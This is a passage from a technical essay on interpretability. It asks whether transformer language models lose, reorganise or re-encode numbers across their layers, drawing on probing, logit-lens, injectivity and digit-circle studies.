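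At the last token of a subject, the probes lost most of their ability within the early layers to identify the preceding tokens, and even the current one. Multi-token words showed the same pattern. On ordinary text the decline was gradual, and the probes for the next token improved as the others got worse, much as in the 2019 next-word model.

Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model overwrites the separate tokens as it assembles the concept they name. If so, the probes' failure need not mean that information is missing. Anyone who knows that the concept is *Star Wars* can name both tokens, but a linear probe trained on general text may not be able to recover them. Similarly, combining the digits 5, 6, 7 and 8 into the value 5678 could make the digits hard for a probe to read, even though the layer still represents the number.

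The study provides little direct evidence about numbers. Feucht and colleagues excluded dates, sums of money and other numerical expressions from their tests on named entities in Wikipedia, because they thought that models might treat digits differently. They separately searched for sequences whose probe confidence dropped sharply between layers 1 and 9, and the top result for Llama-3-8B on Wikipedia text was "1992 births". This hints that years can undergo erasure too, but it rests on two occurrences. The timing also fits poorly, because token erasure happens early and numerical order declines later.

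### The tunnel in image networks

Image classifiers are a cleaner case because many of them have no attention and only one state per image in each layer, so no other position can restore what a layer drops. In *The Tunnel Effect* (2023), Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues trained MLPs, which are stacks of simple layers; VGGs, an older convolutional design; and ResNets, whose layers add to a running sum as a transformer's do. The training images were small photographs in 10 or 100 classes.

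They attached a linear probe to every layer and noted the first layer where the probe reached 95% of the network's final accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 10 classes, this was layer 4 of 13 in the MLP, layer 7 of 19 in the VGG and layer 20 of 34 in the ResNet. They call the layers after this point the tunnel. In the VGG's tunnel, images of the same class moved closer together and the class centres moved apart. In the MLP and the VGG, the numerical rank of the states fell to roughly the number of classes. This rank is the number of independent directions whose variance is at least a thousandth of the largest.

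Masarczyk and colleagues tested what the tunnel did to other information by freezing the trained networks and training new probes to recognise ten unfamiliar classes from another image set. In most experiments, accuracy was highest at the last layer before the tunnel, then fell as the numerical rank fell. By analogy, a language model could reduce the differences between its representations of numbers that lead to the same next token.

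But neither low rank nor a falling probe score proves that the number is lost. In the case of rank, suppose the number's scale in layer B of the eight-number example were ten times smaller, so that the states were $(0.03x,\ 5p)$. The variance of $0.03x$ would be about 0.0002 times that of $5p$, so the numerical rank would be 1, yet the number would still be exactly recoverable.

The length of the tunnel also varies. With 100 classes instead of 10, the ResNet's tunnel began at layer 29 instead of layer 20. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so its tunnel might be short if this pattern holds, although classes and tokens are not closely comparable. *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024) criticises the original experiments for using only 32 × 32 pixel images and for not controlling for data augmentation (training on altered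 copies of images). One of its comparisons used two 17-layer VGG networks that differed only in the resolution of their training images. The tunnel covered layers 9 to 16 at 32 × 32 pixels, but only layers 13 to 16 at 224 × 224.

*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) extends part of this pattern to large pretrained transformers. It reports that the best layer for a probe moves earlier as the test data differ more from the pretraining data. This fits the idea that late layers specialise, but it has the same limit as the other probe results.

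### A proof that different prompts stay distinct

The main reply to the case for loss is mathematical. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a decoder-only transformer is, with probability one, injective, meaning that it gives every prompt a different final state at its last token. The result also applies when the number is not at the end of the prompt. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the state at the 8 of 5678 is the same as if the prompt had ended there, and it must differ from the state at the 9 of 5679.

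The proof compares two prompts $s$ and $s'$. If $r(s;\theta)$ is the last token's final state in a network with parameters $\theta$, the squared distance between the two states is

$$D(\theta) = \left\| r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \right\|^2$$

The building blocks of a typical transformer are real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes them around every point, so $D$ is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one setting of the parameters that separates the two prompts, so $D$ is not zero everywhere. If a developer draws the starting parameters from a continuous distribution, the chance of landing on that set is zero. A step of gradient descent, the basic training method, cannot flatten a region with volume into a set without volume, so the chance remains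 zero after any finite number of steps. Since a limited vocabulary and prompt length allow only finitely many prompts, the result holds for all pairs at once.

In the eight-number example, if the first coordinate is $wx$ for some weight $w$, two numbers with the same $p$ share a state only when $w$ is exactly 0, as in layer C. A weight drawn at random will not be exactly 0, but it can be 0.000001. The theorem therefore rules out identical states for different numbers but sets no minimum distance between those states.

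The theorem's assumptions are mostly realistic. It requires real-analytic activation functions, which Nikolaou and colleagues found in all 18 models they checked, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. It also assumes exact real arithmetic and plain gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the argument to each layer separately and to an idealised form of Adam, a common optimiser for language models. The extension does not cover clipping, which caps the size of updates, or low-precision training, and both are common. Neither proof covers image networks.

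Where the theorem does apply, the data-processing inequality becomes an equality, and no layer loses any information about the number. An estimate that falls with depth, like the one for the 2019 next-word model, would then reflect the limited resolution of the clusters rather than a strict loss of information.

### The search for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues also searched trained models for collisions, meaning pairs of different prompts with the same state. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, code and other text, and compared the last-token states of all pairs, about 5 billion in each test. They found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two states was 0.001 at the first layer, 0.129 halfway through and 0.620 at the end, all far above their threshold of 0.000001. For GPT-2 Small and a small Gemma model, they also took the ten prompts with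 the closest states and extended each with every token in the vocabulary, one at a time. They found no collisions among the resulting pairs, more than 343 billion per model.

Nikolaou and colleagues tested more directly whether networks merge inputs with the same continuation. They placed 10,000 different passages before the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox, so that the next word was always "dog". At the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest states were still 6.2 apart, so a transformer can make the same prediction for two prompts without giving them the same state.

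The states get longer with depth, which weakens the increase in distance as evidence. When von Strauss divided the distances by the average length of the states in Llama and Qwen models, the results stayed roughly level across layers, so late layers neither pushed prompts closer together in relative terms nor separated them much better. Both searches also used general text, and most of the sampled prompts differed in many tokens. A test of numerical loss needs prompts that differ only in a number.

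### Rounding, and what a decoder has to do

Computers store states with limited precision, so two states can be different in theory and identical in memory. von Strauss tested this by rounding the stored states of the models more and more coarsely. With $b$ bits per coordinate, the gap between neighbouring values is

$$\delta = \frac{2R}{2^b - 1}$$

where $R$ is the largest absolute value of any coordinate in that layer. Rounding moves each coordinate by at most $\delta/2$. In $d$ dimensions, no two states can merge as long as $\delta < m/\sqrt{d}$, where $m$ is the smallest distance between any two of them. Since $R$ depends on the largest coordinate, a few extreme values can make the rounding coarser for all the others.

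Von Strauss found no collisions in the models' normal 16-bit format or at 8 bits. At 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers. The faint version of layer B, with states $(0.03x,\ 5p)$, would behave similarly. At 8 bits the gap between rounded values is about 0.04, and all eight numbers still have distinct states. At 4 bits the gap is about 0.67, so the first coordinate always rounds to 0 and only 1 of the 3 bits is left. This makes loss more plausible under coarse rounding, although von Strauss rounded the states only after the models had finished running. Nikolaou and colleagues instead rounded the weights of three models to 4 bits, left the states unrounded, and found no collisions.

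Von Strauss also reports that states move less per changed token in longer prompts. Much of this may be due to the measure, which divides the distance between the states of two randomly chosen texts by the number of positions at which the texts differ. Two unrelated texts differ almost everywhere, so the divisor grows with length even if the distance stays the same. The result therefore does not show that a model loses information about a single number in a long text.

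Even without rounding, distinct states are useful only if something can tell them apart. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered prompts from models' states with an algorithm called SIPIT, which works one token at a time. It proposes a first token, runs the model on it and compares the resulting state with the recorded one. When they match, it accepts the token and moves on to the next position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from the states of GPT-2 Small, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt. It also recovered every token from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights.

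But SIPIT needs the recorded states at every position, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave recovery from the last state alone to future work. When SIPIT reaches the last digit of 5678, it has already identified 567 and has to find only one more token. Its success therefore doesn't show that the state at the 8 is enough to recover the whole number. If the rest of the prompt were known, one could run the model on all 9,000 four-digit numbers and look for the matching state, but a later layer cannot run such a search because it has only one attention step and one MLP block.

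*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) treats a model as invertible only if someone can find a working inverse in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that missing information is not why probes fail. Their theorem supports this for exact states, but a number can still be encoded too weakly to survive rounding or in too complex a form for the next layer to extract. Research on usable information, which counts only what a limited decoder can recover, addresses that kind of loss.

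## The case that later layers turn to predicting the next token

A model can predict the "and" in "the sum of 5678 and 1234" without the exact value of 5678. If later layers reorganise the hidden state at the final digit, 8, around that prediction, numerical order will weaken there even if the state still contains the number. The workshop paper that reported the fall in orderliness linked it partly to next-token prediction.

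### What later tokens can read

Later tokens never read a number's final state. In layer $l$, attention reads token $j$ through two vectors, a key and a value:

$$k_{l,j} = W_K\,\mathrm{LN}(h_{l-1,j}), \qquad v_{l,j} = W_V\,\mathrm{LN}(h_{l-1,j})$$

Here LN is the normalisation step, and $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned matrices. Later tokens receive token $j$'s value in proportion to attention weights computed from queries and keys. Keys and values both come from the state that enters the layer. *TokenGate* (2026), a paper on faster prompt processing, describes how a model caches every layer's keys and values so that each new token can attend to them. In a 32-layer model, the last keys and values come from $h_{31}$, and the final state $h_{32}$ goes only to the output head. The number could therefore be absent from $h_{32}$ at the 8 and still reach the answer position through the cache.

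Training signals follow the same routes. If $E_j$ is the prediction error at position $j$ and $E$ is the sum of these errors, then

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial h_{32,i}} = \frac{\partial E_i}{\partial h_{32,i}}, \qquad \frac{\partial E}{\partial h_{l,i}} = \sum_{j \ge i} \frac{\partial E_j}{\partial h_{l,i}} \quad \text{for } l < 32$$

The state at the token "8" in an earlier layer can reduce errors at any later position, including the answer position, but its state in the final layer can reduce only the error in predicting the next token, "and".

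*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes two ways that computation at one position can help a model predict later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes something mainly to help at later positions. "Breadcrumbs" are features that serve the immediate prediction and also happen to help later. The paper measures pre-caching by comparing ordinary transformers with ones trained without regard to later tokens. A small transformer clearly learned to pre-cache in an artificial task that required it. In natural language, breadcrumbs explained most of the effect, though pre-caching became more important in larger models. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) likewise found that, in Google's Gemma 2, pre-cached features contributed less to predicting tokens further ahead than features serving the next token did.

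The size of 5678 is a good candidate for pre-caching because it matters little for predicting "and" but a great deal for predicting the sum. Once the last layer that needs a pre-cached number has read it, the number has no further use at its own position. Results from Mamidanna and colleagues suggest that this happens about halfway through Llama-3-8B when the model adds three numbers.

However, training would not remove the number just because it doesn't reward keeping it. The residual stream carries everything forward by default, and a layer applies the same weights at every position, including those where numbers still matter. The number fades only if it interferes with the prediction or if something larger in the stream outweighs it.

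The current token's embedding can interfere with predicting the next token in models that use the same matrix for the embedding and the output head. For example, the state at the token 8 starts as the embedding $e_8$. If a share $c$ of that vector remains at the end, it adds $c\,\|e_8\|^2$ to the score for another 8, leaving aside the final normalisation. Unless a second 8 is likely, later layers have to cancel or outweigh this contribution. Models with separate matrices have less need to do this, because the input vector for 8 need not raise the score for 8.

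*Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such remnants of the input harm prediction. The experiments used small GPT-2-style models in which a gate could shrink the incoming stream at a layer before the layer added its own output. During training, the models learned to apply the gate mainly at the final layer. Accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points on four text datasets. This suggests that what remains of the input interferes slightly with prediction near the end of the network, but the interference doesn't fully explain the results, because a fixed reduction worked best at the first layer.

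### Reading a half-finished state as a prediction

The logit lens shows when states begin to resemble outputs. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in the post *interpreting GPT*. For a state $h_l$, the lens computes

$$p_l = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_l)\big)$$

where $W_U$ is the output head. At the last layer, this is the model's real prediction. At earlier layers, it is the prediction that the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing.

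In the 48-layer version of GPT-2, the token that ended up ranked first was usually near the top by the middle layers, and later layers refined the choice. In one of the post's examples, the text was the start of "a model with 175 billion parameters". At 175, the intermediate guess was "million", and in later layers it was a comma. So the states at 175 came to resemble a unit of quantity and then a punctuation mark, neither of which depends much on whether the number is 175 or 176.

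According to the same post, a state begins as token $i$ and has to end as a prediction of token $i+1$, so the longer it resembles the input, the fewer layers remain for the conversion. In GPT-2, the resemblance to the input dropped sharply after the first layer. Lys and colleagues found a much later switch in the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B. For 1,000 Wikipedia passages, they checked whether the lens ranked the input token or the next token among its top five. The input token dominated until around layer 17, then the next token did. In one passage, the lens still read the state at "musical" as "musical" at layer 20, and then as "instrument". Two other models also switched, at different depths, and even within one passage different tokens switched at different layers.

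The input can remain in a model's states even when the lens doesn't show it. The post notes that a model could rotate its states at every layer, which would preserve all the information but make the lens useless. It also describes a test in which the model had to repeat the word "plasma". The correct prediction appeared only in the last few layers, so the model must have kept the word in some form that the lens did not show at the later position.

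A trained lens corrects for such changes of direction. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* fits one for every layer of eight models from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 families. Each lens applies a learned linear correction to the state, then the usual output head. At the first layer, this recovers the model's final choice at roughly a fifth to a third of positions, while the plain logit lens recovers it at about 1%. The paper takes this as evidence that predictive information is present from the start in a form that the output head cannot yet decode. But a linear correction can also learn which token usually follows which, such as "of" after "sum", so part of the early success may come from the lens rather than the model. The late rise of the plain logit lens is stronger evidence of a change in the network, because that lens requires no training of its own.

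### Four stages

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) combined the logit lens with other evidence to propose that language models process text in four stages. They studied models from five families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

Lad and colleagues began by deleting a layer from each model, so that the residual stream passed straight to the next one, or swapping two neighbouring layers. Without retraining, the models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy in predicting the next token. Changes to the middle layers did little damage, and swapping usually did less than deleting. But deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic in every model, and swapping the last two layers was almost as bad in some. Lad and colleagues attribute the robustness of the middle layers to the residual stream, which lets several layers contribute to the same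 prediction.

The uneven damage suggested that layers at different depths have different functions. In the first stage, detokenisation, attention concentrates on nearby tokens and joins them into words and names. A model that receives 5, 6, 7 and 8 as separate tokens would begin to combine them at this stage. In the second stage, feature engineering, the model builds features that represent the input's meaning. Lad and colleagues trained linear probes to judge whether a word such as "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences. The probes' accuracy peaked in the middle layers and then fell. At that peak, the logit lens still gave very uncertain predictions, so the probes could detect the meaning before it had much effect on the choice of the next token.

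The third stage, prediction ensembling, begins around the middle of the network and turns these features into candidates for the next token. Lad and colleagues identified the responsible MLP neurons from their weights. An active neuron adds a fixed vector $w_{\text{out}}$ to the stream, which changes the token scores by $W_U w_{\text{out}}$. The change is close to zero for most tokens, but prediction neurons greatly raise the scores of a few tokens, and suppression neurons greatly lower the scores of a few. Prediction neurons became more common through the second half of the network and peaked at about 85% of its depth. Probes that used groups of prediction neurons to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing" did better than any single-neuron probe, and sometimes better than the model itself.

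In the last stage, residual sharpening, suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons, and the MLP blocks write larger vectors to the residual stream. Lad and colleagues suggest that this removes features that would only add noise to the prediction. When they ran a block of layers from the second half of a model twice, the model's predictions became more certain.

The stages could explain a fall in numerical order, which may build up while the model works out what the input means and weaken when prediction takes over. But the damage tests used general text and three benchmarks, none of which tests arithmetic. A model may still handle ordinary sentences after losing a middle layer but fail at addition if that layer moves the numbers to the answer position.

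### A rich middle and a specialised end

The shape of the whole cloud of states changes with depth as well. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, measured its intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent features needed to describe where a state lies among its neighbours. In $d$ dimensions, the number of points within a distance $r$ grows as $r^d$. If $r_k$ is the distance to a point's $k$-th nearest neighbour, it follows that

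$$d \approx \frac{\ln 2}{\ln\,(r_{2k}/r_k)}$$

Cheng and colleagues estimated dimension from how much farther from a point one must go to include twice as many neighbours. On a line, the distance doubles, while in ten dimensions it increases by only about 7%.

They applied it to the last token of 20-token passages in five models, each with 32 layers. In four of the models, the intrinsic dimension rose to a peak that started around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT-6.7B, the peak lasted from about layer 17 to 23. The peaks were much lower for shuffled text and absent in untrained models, so they reflect something the models learned.

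Around the peak, the passages that were nearest neighbours in the first layer no longer tended to be neighbours. The same kind of change would appear in a study of numerical order if 7 and 8 started out adjacent and then moved apart because their contexts differed. Some information also became harder to recover with probes. The closest of these tests to a numerical one was a probe for the number of tokens in a sentence, and its accuracy fell sharply at the start of the peak or shortly before. Probes for grammar and plausibility, however, were most accurate during the peak and stayed nearly as accurate afterwards.

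Cheng and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that grammar and meaning remain useful for predicting the next token right up to the final layer. On this account, a number should remain readable only if the next token depends on it. The pattern isn't perfect, however. A probe for the presence of particular words got worse before the peak and then partly recovered, probably because the model was preparing to output a word.

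Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, found that the last layer is often a poor source of general information. They used each layer's states as summaries of texts in 32 tasks, such as sorting texts by topic or finding similar ones. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the final one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. They suggest that the last layer can become too specialised for the training objective. The pattern also held for BERT, a masked language model, so next-token prediction can't be the only cause. Any objective that makes a model output tokens might have this effect.

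Skean and colleagues also report that models trained on next-token prediction compress their states in the middle layers. This can be true even though intrinsic dimension is high there, because the two measures differ. Skean and colleagues measured how evenly the variance is spread over directions, which drops when a few directions become very large. Intrinsic dimension depends on close neighbours and can stay high even if one direction dominates the overall spread. An order score based on the main axis could therefore be low in a middle layer that is otherwise rich in information.

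### Changing the number early and the answer late

The evidence so far is mostly descriptive, but Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, tested the change of function by editing states. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B 144 calendar questions such as "Four months from March is". The models answered 95%, 85% and 70% of them correctly, respectively.

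To change an input at layer $L$, they averaged the states at the token "April" and the states at the token "March" over many prompts, and added the difference to the state at "March":

$$V_L(\text{March}, \text{April}) = \overline{h_L(\text{April})} - \overline{h_L(\text{March})}$$

They did the same with number words, for example to turn "Four" into "Five". To change the output instead, they grouped the prompts by the month the model predicted, averaged the last-token states in each group, and added the difference between two groups' averages to the state at the last token.

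They measured an edit's effect as the change in the gap between the two months' scores. Suppose the model scores July at 12 and August at 4 before the edit, and July at 7 and August at 9 after it. August has gone from 8 points behind to 2 points ahead, an effect of 10.

Edits to the inputs worked mainly in the first two-thirds of the layers, and edits to the output worked mainly in the last third. The switch was sharp and appeared for both the months and the number words, and again in questions about days of the week and hours on a clock.

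Part of this result follows from the design. Every prompt ends in "is", so before the first layer the averages for any two predicted months are identical and their difference is zero. Editing the output can work only after attention has brought in information about the months. Similarly, editing "Four" has no effect on the answer once attention no longer carries information from its position to later tokens, whether or not the late state still contains the number. The experiment therefore shows when the number's position stops affecting the answer, but not what happens to the number there afterwards.

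To learn what the late arrangement represents, Haim and McNamee also compared the angle between two tokens' states with the difference between the models' next-token predictions, using 1,000 Wikipedia passages. In early layers, the two measures were unrelated when the tokens were different words. In the last third of layers, states at smaller angles tended to lead to more similar predictions. Ordinary distance did not show this pattern, because it also depends on the lengths of the states.

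They then edited the direction of a state without changing its length. This still changed the answer when they applied it to the last token in late layers, while changing only the length had almost no effect anywhere. Length has little effect because multiplying a state by a constant multiplies every score from the output head by the same constant, which leaves their ranking unchanged, and the normalisation before the output head removes most of that scaling anyway.

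Changing only the direction of an input state had little effect at any depth, even in early layers where the ordinary edit worked. This is harder to explain, because attention normalises a state before computing keys and values, so almost nothing but the state's direction can affect later tokens. Until someone resolves this, the ordinary edits are the safer evidence about the inputs.

### Large updates in a few directions

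The final layers also appear to put the prediction in a form that the output head can use directly. In the eight models studied in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, a last phase took up about 21% of the layers on average. The vectors the layers added to the stream became up to ten times longer in this phase, and in seven of the eight models they were spread over fewer directions. Meanwhile, the share of positions at which the plain logit lens recovered the model's final choice rose from 3–10% to 30–50%.

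Such large updates can lower an order score without changing how the number is encoded, as in layer B of the eight-number example. If a feature relevant to the prediction starts with the same variance as the number and its values then grow tenfold, the number's share of their combined variance drops from half to about 1%.

The paper also found that updates were nearly at right angles to the existing state in all phases. Such updates can add new content, but they can also delete old content. If the number accounts for 1% of a state's squared length, an update that cancels it exactly has a cosine of only −0.1 with the whole state, which is close to a right angle. The paper describes its evidence as correlational, and it made no edits that could show which updates matter.

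### What this predicts for numbers

If later layers reorganise states around the next token, the arrangement of numbers should depend on what typically follows them. Numerical order should weaken at the number position when the next token has little to do with the number's size, and the states should reflect any way in which the next token does depend on the number. In dates such as "the 21st", the token after the number is often "st", so 1, 21 and 31 should move together, as should 2 and 22 with "nd" and 3 and 23 with "rd". The other 24 numbers up to 31 share "th". A late layer could separate these groups perfectly and have almost no numerical order. In "21 apples", predicting the next token should give no reason to place 21 next to 31.

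If later layers turn to predicting the next token, their states at the answer position should be arranged by the token the model is about to produce. A model that writes one digit at a time starts both 6013 and 6912 with 6, but it starts 6999 with 6 and 7000 with 7. The late states for the first two sums should therefore be more similar than those for the last two, although the first two are much further apart in value. The states would also have changed from encoding a number's size to encoding its digits.

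A rank correlation could easily miss this effect. If the answers ran evenly from 1000 to 9999 and their states formed nine groups in order of the first digit, the correlation would still be about 0.99. Answers of different lengths would give a better test, because 6, 69 and 6912 all begin with the same token. If the model has one token per number and the output head gives neighbouring numbers similar vectors, states arranged for prediction will also be in numerical order. The strong order that AlQuabeh and colleagues found for birth years in later layers therefore does not contradict this view.

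The timing is less clear, because signs of the change appear at different depths. Prediction neurons first appear around the middle, edits to the inputs stop working after about two-thirds, and the output head decodes the prediction well only in roughly the last fifth. The length of that last phase barely changed with model size, so a decline in order caused by it should start proportionally later in deeper networks. Because a decline almost anywhere in the second half would fit this view, timing alone is a weak test of it. The order that Hu and colleagues found for the numbers 1 to 9 at three-quarters depth fits a late change better than an early one.

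### A new function does not rule out a lost number

General stages describe the average token, and a number may behave differently. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between their stages are approximate, that several stages can overlap in one layer, and that individual tokens may follow different paths. Cheng and colleagues found that even within one model, sentence length became hard to read while grammar did not. So even if a layer mainly serves prediction, a number could become hard to read there, as sentence length did, or stay readable, as grammar did.

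A layer can take on a new function and lose information in the same step. In the eight-number example, suppose the next token depends only on the feature $p$. Layers B and C share the second coordinate, $5p$, so an output head that uses only that coordinate gives the same scores for both, and the logit lens cannot distinguish them. In both layers, the angles between states mainly follow the prediction, and the main axis is $p$. These signs of a turn to prediction are equally strong in both layers, although layer B still determines the number exactly and layer C has lost two of the number's three bits.

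Suppression neurons may cancel what remains of an input token when it would otherwise raise the score of a wrong next token. This helps the prediction but deletes information from the direction that held it. The number is then lost unless the state also holds it elsewhere.

A direct test of functional change would put the same numbers in contexts with different continuations, such as dates and quantities of apples, and compare their states at every layer. If the states were arranged according to the likely next tokens in each context, that would be much better evidence about numbers than the general stages of processing are. It would still not show whether the earlier geometric order had become faint or disappeared.

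## The case that the number is rewritten as digits

A language model eventually has to write a number as tokens, and a position on a number line is a poor format for that. Suppose that a model writes one digit at a time, and that the value $v$ of its answer lies along a single direction of the last hidden state. Leaving aside the final normalisation, the output head gives each digit $d$ a score of the form

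$$s_d = a_d v + b_d$$

Each digit's score is a straight line in $v$, so each digit can score highest over only one unbroken range of values. This works for the first digit of a four-digit answer, because 6 has to score highest only from 6000 to 6999. It doesn't work for the last digit, because 2 has to score highest at 6902, 6912 and 6922 but not at the values in between. A model that holds its answer as a value therefore has to convert it into another format before the output head. If digits dominate the late states, those states will show less numerical order even though the model has lost no information.

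### A circle for each digit

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2025) looked for a digit format in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They gave the models numbers up to 2,000, one at a time with no other text, and recorded the state at the number position after every layer. They then trained a circular probe for each digit place at each layer.

The probe treats the ten digits as points on a circle, 36° apart. The target for a digit $t$ is

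$$\mathrm{circle}(t) = \big(\cos(2\pi t/10),\ \sin(2\pi t/10)\big)$$

so the target for 7 is at 252°, or (−0.31, −0.95). The probe itself is a matrix $P$ with two rows, which maps a hidden state $h$ to two coordinates. Training chooses the matrix that brings $Ph$ as close as possible to the targets. To decode a state, one converts the two coordinates into an angle and takes the nearest digit. If the tens probe returns (−0.20, −0.90), the angle is about 257°, and 257 divided by 36 is 7.1, so the tens digit is 7. The probes for the other places supply the remaining digits.

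An output head could read the digit directly from such a circle. If it gives digit $d$ the score $\cos(2\pi d/10)\,z_1 + \sin(2\pi d/10)\,z_2$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the two coordinates, the digit whose angle is nearest to that of the point $(z_1, z_2)$ always gets the highest score.

Levy and Geva trained probes on 1,800 numbers and tested them on the other 200. Averaged over the layers from 3 onwards, the probes got every digit right for 91% of the numbers in Llama and 92% in Mistral, rising to 96% and 100% in the best layer. Probes for most other bases stayed below 20%. Base 5 was an unexplained exception, at 67% and 72%. The Llama result is more surprising because Llama has a single token for each number up to 999, so nothing in its input splits 375 into digits. Llama's probes also worked on number words they had not trained on, correctly reading up to 69% of the words from "zero"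 to "fifty".

A probe using a single circle with 2,000 positions, one for each whole value, gave the right number less than 1% of the time on average. Levy and Geva also found linear probes less effective than circular ones, but give no accuracy for a linear probe of the whole value. In the closest available result, from Zhu and colleagues, linear probes came within 1% of the true number less than half the time. But these comparisons favour the digit probes. Neighbouring values on the large circle are only 0.18° apart, so the whole-value probe needs 200 times the precision of a digit probe. Its failure shows that the model does not hold the exact value in this format, but it could still hold an approximate one.

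Llama's mistakes also suggest that it rewrites the number as digits. When it added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. Across sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affected a single digit of the answer. Because Llama writes a sum such as 833 as one token, these errors can't come from writing the digits one after another.

To test whether the model uses the circles, Levy and Geva gave Llama prompts such as "375 + 0 =", which it normally answers with 375. At layer 3, they removed the part of the number's state along the two directions of one digit's probe, then added it back with its sign reversed and its size multiplied by 19. Reversing a point on the circle turns it by 180°, which changes the digit by 5, so an edit to the tens digit should turn 375 into 325.

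The edits produced exactly the intended number 10% to 15% of the time, depending on the digit, and about half of the results were within one step of the intended digit. A comparable edit along a linear value direction succeeded less than 1% of the time. The digit circles therefore affect the output, but the low rate of exact matches suggests that the model also uses other information about the number. Levy and Geva chose the factor of 19 because it was the largest that still made the model answer with a number, so the edited states may be far from naturally occurring ones. The task also favours digits, because repeating 375 doesn't require knowing how large it is.

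### Why 19 and 20 come apart

On a number line, 19 and 20 are neighbours. As strings they share no digit, and the units digit drops from 9 to 0, the largest possible difference. Placing the digits on a circle reduces this difference by putting 9 next to 0, but the tens digit changes as well. If the tens and the units each have a circle of radius 1, adjacent digits are 0.62 apart. Both digits move one step between 19 and 20, so the distance is $\sqrt{0.62^2 + 0.62^2}$, or about 0.87.

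| Pair | Numerical gap | Distance on the two circles |
|---|---|---|
| 18 and 19 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 19 and 20 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 14 and 19 | 5 | 2.00 |
| 10 and 19 | 9 | 0.62 |
| 19 and 29 | 10 | 0.62 |

Suppose that an early layer puts the numbers from 0 to 99 on a straight line and a later layer holds only the two circles. In the early layer, the order score is 1, but a circular probe for the units digit does little better than chance because a linear map can't wind a line around a circle ten times. In the later layer, the digit probes are 100% accurate, so every number is still distinct. But if the units circle is slightly larger than the tens circle, the main axis lies in the units circle, and the order score, which is that axis's rank correlation with the numbers, can't exceed 0.1. A linear probe for the value reaches an $R^2$ of only about 0.63, similar to its result for the single circle in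 the eight-number example.

### Waves of many lengths

A real code need not choose between a line and separate digits. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, studied the embedding matrices of models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families. All of these models have one token for each integer from 0 to 999. In most of them, the embeddings of these tokens formed wave-like patterns, and a probe built from waves decoded them best. The probe computes a score for every integer:

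$$f(e) = (W_{\text{out}} S)^\top (W_{\text{in}}\, e)$$

Here $e$ is the embedding of a number, and $S$ is a fixed table that gives each integer its own sines and cosines at many frequencies. The learned matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ reduces the embedding to 100 coordinates, and $W_{\text{out}}$ converts each integer's sines and cosines to 100 coordinates. The probe picks the integer whose coordinates best match those of the embedding. Each model has only one embedding per number, so the probe has to identify numbers that were absent from its training. It can do this because $S$ already contains their sines and cosines.

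A simplified case shows why a plain linear probe misses these values. Suppose an embedding represents each number with two waves, one with a period of 1,000 and one with a period of 10. For 437, the long wave gives the approximate position, and an error of 1° shifts the estimate by about 3. The short wave shows that the last digit is 7, and together the two waves identify the number. But because the short wave repeats a hundred times between 0 and 999, it explains less than 0.01% of the variance in the numbers. A linear probe trained to reduce squared error therefore makes almost no use of the short wave, even though the exact number depends on it.

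In the smallest Llama model, the sinusoidal probe failed on only four numbers: 0, 4, 977 and 999. When Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted these four embeddings to fit the wave pattern, the model's error rate on additions involving them fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. This suggests the model makes some use of the pattern, although they describe the experiment as anecdotal in scale. OLMo 2 32B shows that arithmetic does not require the pattern, since its embeddings contain little of it and it got only 0.05% of additions wrong.

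The waves partly overlap with Levy and Geva's digits. A wave with a period of 10 is a circle for the units digit. But a wave with a period of 100 moves a little with every number, while the circular probe for the tens digit has the same target for every number from 40 to 49. Long waves can therefore keep 39 close to 40 while short ones separate them. This structure exists before the first layer, so later layers don't need to create it.

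### One code through the middle layers

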